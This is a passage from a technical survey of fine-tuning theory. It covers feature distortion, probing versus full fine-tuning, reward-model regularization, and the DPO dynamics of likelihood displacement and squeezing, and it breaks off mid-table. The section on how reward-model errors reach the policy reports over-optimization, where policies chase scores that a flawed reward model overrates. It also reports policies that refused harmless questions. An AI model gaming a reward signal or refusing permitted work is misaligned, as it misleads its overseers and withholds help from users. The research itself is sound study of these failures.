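Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) partly replicated this result in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, but they also found a reversal that is harder to explain. Probing was again far ahead on Living-17 and DomainNet, but after training on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat probing on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, averaging 87.5% against 81.9%. They also measured how similar the features stayed to the pretrained ones, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations and equals 1 for identical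 features. Full fine-tuning lowered CKA to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on Living-17, so the features changed more on the dataset where fine-tuning helped.

The OOD loss itself has persisted in newer work. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) described it in CLIP models, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found it in a larger one, ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning raised that model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.6% to 84.7% but cut its average on four shifted test sets from 72.0% to 65.2%. ImageNetV2 was again the exception, with a gain of 5.4 points. Five of the six alternative methods in the comparison beat the original model on both ImageNet and the shifted average, so adapting to new data does not have to cause the loss.

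### A loss without any feature movement

CLIP allows a stricter test because it can classify images without further training. Its text encoder turns phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into vectors, which together form a "zero-shot" head. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers starting with three different heads. For DomainNet, they trained on photographs and tested on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. The table shows their results for ViT-B/16.

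| Method | DomainNet, in-distribution | DomainNet, OOD | ImageNet, in-distribution | ImageNet, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot head, no training | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Probing | 86.0 | 47.5 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Full fine-tuning from a head of zeros | 87.7 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| LP-FT | 86.7 | 46.0 | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |

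These results contradict the theory in two ways. In-distribution features did not move more than OOD features, and on DomainNet they moved less. LP-FT reduced the movement, but it had the lowest OOD accuracy of all the methods.

The probing row suggests why. Probing does not change the features, yet it scores 10.8 points below the zero-shot head on DomainNet's OOD images, so feature distortion cannot cause that loss. The features support a head that works fairly well on every kind of image, but training on photographs produces a different head, and LP-FT starts from that one. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the training data are sufficient to identify the right head.

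The experiments better support another part of the theory, which implies that fine-tuning should do less damage if the starting head already suits all inputs. Of the three starting heads, the zero-shot head gave the best OOD accuracy. The zero-shot experiment is also the closest of these image experiments to DPO, which keeps the language model's pretrained head. But fine-tuning from the zero-shot head still lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on DomainNet's OOD images and 2.2 points on ImageNet's.

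The ImageNet results also conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, who averaged 48.1% with full fine-tuning and 58.1% with probing on the same network and the same four OOD test sets. Nam and colleagues got 55.6% and 54.4%. Training details could account for much of the difference. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) reports that on ViT-B/16, switching from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to the AdamW optimizer raised OOD accuracy by about 8 points. Keeping SGD but freezing the embedding layer, which holds 0.7% of the weights in a base vision transformer, did about as well. A mismatch between the features and a new head does not obviously explain why such a small change at the other end of the network would help this much.

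### Rival explanations

Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning hurts CLIP by weakening the link between its image features and its text vectors. They measure this with an "energy gap". If *Δ(x)* is the change in the features of image *x*, and *g(t)* is the vector for a random text *t*, the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\Delta(x)\cdot g(t))^2\big]$$

Across several fine-tuning methods, models with a larger gap lost more of their accuracy under shift. The formula is a squared distance that gives some directions more weight than others, so this account keeps the idea from feature distortion that feature changes do harm. It drops the claim that in-distribution features must move more. Feature changes matter only along directions the text vectors use.

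Simplicity bias, a more distinct alternative, is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label, even if a harder one would generalize better. Trivedi and colleagues tested this with "dominoes", images that join a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determines the label, but the digit also predicts it correctly in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples. They then replaced the pictures with ones from STL and paired them with random digits.

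| Agreement in training | Full fine-tuning | Probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.2 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 36.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 27.0 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

Fully fine-tuned models had learned to classify by the digit. They scored at least 97.9% on the STL dominoes when the digits still matched the pictures. The digits are familiar and only their relation to the label has changed, so this kind of failure can occur even when OOD inputs don't lie in directions that the training data miss.

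Distortion and simplicity bias can occur together, and probing limits both, so its success does not separate their effects. Trivedi and colleagues came closer to separating them by training the probe on slightly perturbed features before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, one version of this method raised LP-FT's average OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0%. The CKA score stayed at 0.78 to 0.79, so a smaller overall change in the features cannot explain the gain. On Living-17, the same version made almost no difference.

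### Text classifiers

Tomihari and Sato tested LP-FT on 13 text classification datasets using RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. As with images, LP-FT usually moved the features much less than full fine-tuning did. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the features moved an average distance of 2.3 with LP-FT and 22.3 with full fine-tuning. The exceptions included CB, which has only 225 training examples. On that dataset, LP-FT reduced the distance by less than half.

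Tomihari and Sato's kernel analysis attributes part of this reduction to the size of the head. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, probing increased the head's norm from about 0.8 to about 30, while full fine-tuning barely changed it. Once a classifier gets most examples right, larger scores lower the training loss further, and a probe can enlarge the scores only through the head. To test whether the norm itself matters, they rescaled heads by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger heads led to smaller feature changes in almost every case.

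Changes to the features still affect the output when the head is large. In the kernel approximation, the change in the output is the sum of a part due to the head's update and a part due to the features' update. On CB, the features' part was about 20% of the total size under full fine-tuning and nearly 100% under LP-FT. The features move less under LP-FT, but the large head amplifies the effect of each movement on the output.

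It also makes the classifier overconfident. On BoolQ, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 18.9 percentage points for LP-FT and 13.6 for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced these gaps to 2.4 and 1.8 points. It does not change the predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same.

The out-of-distribution results differ much more from the image results. Tomihari and Sato trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews and tested them on three other collections.

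| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |

Probing scored lowest everywhere. LP-FT's average OOD advantage over full fine-tuning was 0.7 points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.7 points on individual test sets. The most likely reason is that RoBERTa's final features are not good enough for a linear classifier, as probing's weak score on Amazon suggests. If so, these tasks don't meet the conditions under which the theory favors probing.

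The feature distances nevertheless resemble those on Living-17. In one set of measurements, full fine-tuning moved the OOD features 5% to 13% less than the Amazon features, although in another it moved the SST-5 features slightly more. On Living-17, where the gap was 11%, full fine-tuning did 4.4 points worse than probing, but here it beat probing by an average of 6.5 points.

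## Training a reward model with a new output layer

The reward model is closer to the theory's setting than any other part of preference training. Its new head starts with random weights, and developers train it along with the rest of the network on comparisons that cover a small part of what a language model can write. The head has a single output, as the theorem assumes, and unlike a policy's pretrained head, it almost surely has the head alignment error that the proof requires.

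The pairwise loss changes which directions count as missing from the data. In the two-layer linear network, the chosen input *x_w* outscores the rejected input *x_l* by *v·B(x_w − x_l)*, so each pair acts as a single training input, *x_w − x_l*. Features stay fixed in any direction orthogonal to all these differences. If the two responses in each pair differ in tone but never in whether their arithmetic is right, training changes the features for tone but not those for arithmetic. It also changes the head, which uses both, so the model's scores for arithmetic errors can shift even though no pair compared right arithmetic with wrong.

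### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, take the result of Kumar and colleagues as their starting point. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the old text-generation head beside the new reward head. Both heads use the same final hidden states, and training minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_R + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_T$$

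Here *L_R* is the usual pairwise loss, *L_T* is a loss on the text head's probabilities, and *α* is 0.01 by default. If the hidden states lose something the text head needs, the second term rises. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of it, where *π* stands for the text head's probabilities and *β* is 0.1:

- The DPO version is the DPO loss on the same preference pairs, with the base model as the reference.
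- The reference-free version drops the base model to save memory, leaving *−log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x))*.
- The SFT version uses only the chosen response, with the loss *−log σ(β log π(y_w | x))*.

The SFT version is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −100, the loss is 10.00005, almost exactly *β* times the ordinary loss of 100. With *α* at 0.01, the regularizer is therefore nearly the same as ordinary SFT with a weight of about 0.001. Yang and colleagues got similar results when they used the ordinary loss with that weight.

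GRM's DPO and SFT terms come from an adversarial objective, in which the reward model must fit the comparisons while a policy is optimized to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Substituting the known formula for the optimal policy into this objective gives the two terms. But the derivation requires the text probabilities to be those of the policy that is optimal for the reward. GRM drops this requirement because its two heads share only the hidden states, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

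### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Most of the experiments trained Gemma-2B-it or Mistral-7B-Instruct, two small open models, on pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection. For OOD tests, Yang and colleagues used HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), human judgments from the chatbot test MT-Bench, and RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the Gemma models ranked correctly. GRM in the table uses the SFT regularizer.

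| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Standard reward model | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen network | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Standard reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
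| 400,000 | Frozen network | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Standard reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM did best in every comparison in the table, and its lead over the standard model was usually larger on out-of-distribution data. The choice of regularizer made little difference with 400,000 pairs, but with 40,000 the SFT-regularized version scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment and the DPO-regularized version 71.6%. On RewardBench, a GRM with a linear reward head raised the Mistral model's average from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000.

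The tradeoff that Kumar and colleagues predicted appears only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs. With that much data, the frozen network scored 3.7 points higher than the standard model on HHH-Alignment but did worse on familiar comparisons, and the two were level on MT-Bench. With more data, the standard model was ahead everywhere. Yang and colleagues explain that the extra trainable weights help more when the dataset is large. The linear theory is also consistent with this, since a larger dataset leaves fewer directions uncovered.

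These runs also differ from the theory's setting because they used LoRA, which limits each layer's update to a low-rank matrix. This limit doesn't rule out distortion, because in the two-layer network with one output, the gradient for *B* is itself a rank-one matrix. The only full fine-tuning result is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, while another group's standard reward model, with the same base model and data, scored 84.7%.

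### Distortion or ordinary overfitting

Yang and colleagues say that GRM both mitigates feature distortion and prevents overfitting. Their accuracy scores can't distinguish between these two effects, and reduced overfitting would explain several of the scores at least as well as reduced distortion would.

GRM also improved accuracy on familiar comparisons, by 2.9 points with 8,000 pairs and 2.7 with 40,000, although distortion should mainly hurt accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that reward models overfit quickly when trained for more than one pass over the data, with worse loss on held-out comparisons of the same kind. Averaging the scores of three standard reward models also helped, though it does nothing to protect their features. With 400,000 pairs, it raised the HHH-Alignment score from 73.4% to 76.8%, about half of GRM's gain, and slightly beat GRM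 on MT-Bench. Label smoothing, which only softens the training labels, raised the Mistral model's score on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 57.9% to 79.7% with 40,000 pairs, though it lowered the safety score.

The best evidence that features are preserved comes from a variant that regularizes on ordinary pretraining text, which contains no information about which responses people prefer. With 40,000 preference pairs, this variant raised the HHH-Alignment score from 70.3% to 74.5%. Regularizing on the chosen responses instead raised it to 78.7%, so half of that larger gain seems to depend on the preference data. The two kinds of text worked equally well on MT-Bench.

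As with the image classifiers, a direct test would measure how far the hidden states move for familiar and unfamiliar responses, then refit the head on labelled OOD comparisons. If the new head recovered the lost accuracy in the standard model but added little in GRM, the loss would have come from a mismatch between the features and the original head. Yang and colleagues ran neither part of this test. They also didn't try LP-FT, which would change the starting head without adding a text loss.

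In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fit the reward model's new head as a probe on the SFT model's features before training the whole network. They cite Kumar and colleagues for the claim that this "prevents feature distortion". Their main result is a 79.4% win rate for a policy trained with an average of several reward models over one trained with a single reward model. Because this comparison tests averaging, it can't show what the probed head contributes.

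In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) measured hidden states directly in a related case. They took two finished reward models and trained them further on 1,000 response pairs from one domain. In a control experiment, both responses in each pair gave sound medical advice, and the label favored the politer one. They then tested the models on pairs of sound and harmful advice in eight domains. In the Llama-based model, the angle between the final hidden states of the two responses shrank from about 28° to 4°. The head turned by less than half a degree, though they note that this may depend on the low learning rate and the single pass over the data.

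The features changed drastically, but not clearly unevenly across domains. The average gap between the scores of sound and harmful advice fell by 94% in the medical domain and by 90% to 93% in the seven others. The model still scored the sound advice higher in 90.5% of the pairs, so it kept most of the ranking. These models started with trained heads, and all eight domains consist of similar requests for advice, so the experiment doesn't settle what happens with a random head and more distant data.

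### Frozen networks and pretrained heads

Newer comparisons give little support for freezing the whole network. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports that LoRA consistently beat training only the head across the parts of RewardBench. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of freezing Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, depends on the training pairs. With 15,000 curated preference pairs, training the network as well as the head raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. A frozen network matched full fine-tuning when the rejected response was instead the original image caption with a detail changed, such as a red fence turned blue.

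Li and colleagues also found that the final layer is a poor place to attach a head to a frozen network. The best layer was 4 to 12 layers below the top, and using it instead of the final layer added 5.8 points in the 4-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues' frozen baseline used the final hidden states, so it may understate how much the pretrained network already encodes about quality.

Another option is to keep the pretrained head instead of adding a new one. A generative reward model reads a prompt with both responses and uses that head to output the label of the better one, "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They also tried freezing part of the network and adding Yang and colleagues' SFT regularizer.

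| Base model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench (OOD) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | New head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 8B | New head, partly frozen | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama 8B | New head, SFT regularizer | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3B | New head | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3B | New head, partly frozen | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
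| Llama 3B | New head, SFT regularizer | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

At both model sizes, the model with a new head did better on familiar comparisons and the generative model did better on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if a new head caused distortion. But the generative model also processes both responses together, while the model with a new head scores each separately. Wang and colleagues attribute the generative model's advantage to harder and more varied training examples that leave less room for overfitting. The regularizer also lowered every average for the smaller model.

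*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison on a related task, in which language models classify prompts as safe or unsafe, either through a new head or by generating a verdict with the pretrained one. On two out-of-distribution test sets, WildJailbreak and ToxicChat, the pretrained head scored only 0.7 to 1.4 points higher, within the usual variation between runs. Full fine-tuning did slightly better than LoRA with both kinds of head. Training the model to give a reason along with its verdict had a much larger effect, raising the LoRA model's WildJailbreak score from 55.7 to 69.0. If reward models behave similarly, most of the advantage of generative reward models comes from the task format rather than from keeping the pretrained head.

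*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes attempts to build a generative reward model that writes a critique before scoring. This failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and succeeded only with a related model that had already been trained in reasoning.

Preserving pretrained features can also preserve faults. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that the values these models favor differ significantly depending on the language model each one started from. Ordinary reward training evidently leaves much of the pretrained model in place.

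### How the errors reach the policy

Training pushes a policy toward the reward model's errors, because a response that the model overrates gets as much reward as a good one. In over-optimization, the policy's scores keep rising while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. Yang and colleagues measured this with a "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment. They used it to label 20,000 pairs for training the other reward models, and later to grade the responses that those models rated highly.

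In one test, each reward model picked the best of up to 405 responses to a prompt. With Mistral-based reward models, the responses GRM picked reached an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for those the standard model picked. In PPO training, the gold score began to fall early with the standard model but kept rising with GRM. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, the usual safeguard against over-optimization, so GRM's advantage might be smaller in runs that include one.

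Li and colleagues found, however, that a reward model's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved the selection of responses. Their most useful model for image captions, trained on the policy's own successes and errors, scored lower on the benchmark than the models it outperformed.

All of this can happen without distortion. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the SFT model's responses will generally differ from the one that best fits a later policy's responses. They therefore retrain the reward model during RLHF, giving more weight to old response pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. They also update the KL penalty's reference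 model to the latest policy.

This raised the win rate of Pythia-1B's summaries against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. The reweighting may have contributed little, because the weights are raised to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. In a separate run, moving the reference model without retraining the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and one round of the full method reached 68.6%.

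A faulty reward model can therefore lower a policy's capabilities even if the policy's features are intact. In Yang and colleagues' examples, policies trained with ordinary reward models ignored instructions, refused harmless questions and reasoned worse on a math problem. Such failures would count as part of the alignment tax in a capability test, although they may only reflect what the reward model rewarded.

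## What preference losses do to a language model's hidden states

DPO keeps the model's pretrained head, so it avoids the randomly initialized head that makes distortion likely in a reward model. Training still changes the hidden states, but most theory about DPO concerns response probabilities, which can shift a lot even when the hidden states stay the same.

### The theorem's premises in a policy

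The theorem of Kumar and colleagues doesn't cover policies. Comparing its premises with the conditions in DPO suggests which parts of the argument could carry over, but this comparison is informal analysis, not a published theorem.

The head makes the largest difference. The pretrained head isn't exactly right, because the best policy for a given reward differs from the reference model, but it is far closer than a random head would be. The theorem's lower bound shrinks as the head's error shrinks.

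The features are good in that they already support fluent text, whether people would choose or reject it. It is less certain that they encode quality in a form a linear head can use, since Li and colleagues got better reward scores from layers below the top. If the final features don't encode it, then according to the theory, it is better to change them.

Preference data are narrow in subject and style, but they probably cover every direction at the last layer at least slightly. The model produces a hidden state for every token, so 41 responses of 100 tokens each contain more hidden states than a 4,096-dimensional space has dimensions. In a deep, nonlinear network, training also moves the features of unfamiliar inputs. A policy is therefore unlikely to have any features that stay exactly fixed, and the important question is how unequally they move.

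DPO looks worse than the theorem's setting only in its loss. Squared error can reach zero, at which point training stops, but the DPO loss only approaches zero as the margin grows without limit. If the model can keep widening the margin on every pair at once, no finite weights minimize the loss, and the weights keep changing until someone ends the run. The pretrained head therefore removes much of the initial reason for distortion, but unlike a probed head in the linear network with perfect features, it doesn't make the gradient vanish.

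### The DPO gradient

Write *Δ* for the difference of log-ratios:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The loss on one pair is then *−log σ(βΔ)*. The derivative of *−log σ(z)* is *−σ(−z)*, and the reference probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big),\qquad g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\quad g_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

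A training step moves the weights against this gradient, so *g_w* pushes the probability of the chosen response up and *−g_l* pushes that of the rejected one down. The factor *k = βσ(−βΔ)* scales both pushes. With *β* at 0.1, *k* is 0.05 when *Δ* is 0 and about 0.012 when *Δ* is 20. At *Δ* = 20, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of almost 500 million, but *k* is still about a quarter of its original value.

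The policy and the reference model start out identical, so every pair begins at *Δ* = 0 and gets the same initial factor, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive what one small step does to each response. In terms of log-probabilities, with learning rate *η*, the changes are

$$\text{chosen: } \eta k\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \text{rejected: } \eta k\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

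The margin grows by *ηk‖g_w − g_l‖²*, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever *g_w·g_l* is larger than *‖g_w‖²*. This can happen only if the rejected response has the larger gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions. In a run on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the chosen responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, and the measured *‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l* also went from positive to negative.

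### How the gradient reaches the hidden state

The simplest case has one prompt and two responses of a single token each. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, work out its gradients. Let *h* be the final hidden state after the prompt, and let *c_w* and *c_l* be the head's columns for the chosen and rejected tokens. A step then moves

- *h* in the direction *c_w − c_l*,
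- *c_w* in the direction *h*,
- *c_l* in the direction *−h*,

and leaves the other columns alone.

An invented example shows how moving *h* can go wrong. The vocabulary has three tokens: the chosen token "No", with the column (−2, 1), the rejected token "Never", with (−3, 0), and "Yes", with (2, 0). The difference *c_w − c_l* is (1, 1). In the table, the hidden state moves in that direction while the head stays fixed, with *β* at 0.1.

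| Hidden state | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Never" | Probability of "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| (0, 4) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| (1, 5) | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| (2, 6) | 0.12 | under 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The loss falls in every row, but by the last row the model answers "Yes". "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, and subtracting their columns cancels most of what they share. The difference points partly toward "Yes".

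If the hidden state is frozen and only the head learns, the score of "No" rises, the score of "Never" falls and the score of "Yes" stays the same, so "No" can only become more likely. Its log-probability grows at the rate *k(1 − p_w + p_l)‖h‖²*, where *p_w* and *p_l* are the probabilities of "No" and "Never". For one pair of single-token responses, the chosen response can therefore lose probability only if the features move. Feature distortion in the classifier sense depends on how the features of *other* inputs move, so this movement alone does not count as distortion.

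### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues call it "likelihood displacement" when training lowers the loss but makes the chosen responses less likely on average. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In a minimal test, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

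| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, probability moved to other spellings of the chosen token. When they had similar meanings, some probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning, as in the invented example.

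Longer responses add another cause. The model applies the same output head at every position, so an update to a token's column from a position with hidden state *h* also changes that token's score at a position with hidden state *h′*, in proportion to *h·h′*. If the two responses have similar hidden states, the chosen response's updates raise the same scores that the rejected response's updates lower, so they work against each other.

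Razin and colleagues turn this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big(\sum_{i} h^w_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{j} h^l_j\Big)-\Big\|\sum_{i} h^w_i\Big\|^2$$

Here *hᵢʷ* is the hidden state from which the model predicts the *i*-th token of the chosen response, and *hⱼˡ* is the hidden state from which it predicts the *j*-th token of the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the condition *g_w·g_l > ‖g_w‖²*, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. These coefficients are mostly positive in practice, and CHES sets them all to one.

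These terms come from updates to the head, so with longer responses, displacement can occur without any change in the features. Suppose the chosen response is "no", the rejected one is "never no no", all the hidden states are nearly identical, and the model gives each token a low probability. A training step then pushes the head's column for "no" up once and down twice, so "no" becomes less likely even with the rest of the network frozen.

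The theory also treats each final hidden state as a separate trainable parameter. In this simplified model, training changes only the shared head and the features of the training texts. The features of all other texts stay fixed, much as features orthogonal to the data do in the linear network. This uneven movement is therefore an assumption of the theory, not a prediction about real models.

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and training models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Training lowered the probability of the chosen responses more in groups with higher CHES scores, and raised it in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the edit distance between the responses nor the dot product of their last hidden states predicted the change.

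Response length may explain part of this success. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score by adding positive terms. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Ranking pairs by length difference would have been a useful comparison.

Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had written itself. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

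The same mechanism could explain why several groups have found that DPO hurts performance on mathematics and reasoning tests. Razin and colleagues point out that only a few responses to such problems are correct, so almost any displacement moves probability to wrong ones. A model could fail in this way even if its features still encoded the right answer.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the falling probabilities differently. They isolate the downward push on a rejected token and calculate its effect on all the others, with the features frozen. If *p_z* is the probability of token *z*, and *s* combines the size of the step with the squared length of the hidden state, the scores change by

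$$+\,s\,p_z \ \text{ for every other token } z,\qquad -\,s\,(1-p_l)\ \text{ for the rejected token}$$

The most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. Softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so tokens with small increases can end up less likely than before. The table shows this for four tokens with *s* = 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
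|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains about 0.10, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration on the most likely token the squeezing effect. Pushing down A, which was already likely, raises all the others instead. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely other token always gains it. The effect tends to be stronger when the model is more confident and when the rejected token is less likely. They expect it to be worse with preference pairs from other models, because the policy would rarely write the rejected responses itself.

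They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and shuffled words. Nearly all of them became less likely during DPO. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, measured along the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. These tokens may not form a good answer, and a more concentrated distribution makes repetitive text more likely.

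Jian and colleagues saw a similar shift with whole responses. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and trained a model to prefer five correct ones to five incorrect ones. The correct answers became more likely, but so did the answer that had been most likely before training, which was in neither group.

### Which explanation fits

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't explain displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland prove it. If both tokens follow the same prompt, the upward push on the chosen token changes every other score by *−s·p_z*, which cancels the *+s·p_z* from the downward push on the rejected token. Only the scores of the two compared tokens change, and the chosen token's score rises.

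Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when they are dissimilar. Two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, their hidden states differ, so the pushes only partly cancel. The two explanations are therefore compatible, though neither shows how large each effect is in a real response.

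Squeezing involves no change in the features, and later work often still treats them as fixed. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes DPO as a classification problem with fixed features. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) has separate chapters on the probabilities of language-model responses and on how features adapt when training starts from a probed head.

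For full language models, Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one training example on different responses stays roughly stable. They estimated this influence from changes in the outputs, because computing it directly takes too much computation, and found it fairly stable in both SFT and DPO. Severe distortion would probably have disrupted this stability, so the result is mild evidence against it, but the estimate is too indirect to rule distortion out.

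### Gating the push on rejected responses

The factor *k* shrinks as the margin grows, but perhaps not enough to prevent squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. The gradient from these rejected responses stays too large even after DPO reduces its weight.

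Mouiche and Bahi tested this idea by weakening the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate that depends on the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when this mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.007 when it is close to zero.

They compared the gate with two methods that limit the margin directly. IPO (identity preference optimization) penalizes the squared distance between *Δ* and a fixed target, so its loss does have a finite minimum. Cal-DPO adds to the DPO loss a term that also pulls toward a fixed target. The table shows how log-probabilities in Pythia-410M changed from their values before preference training.

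| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
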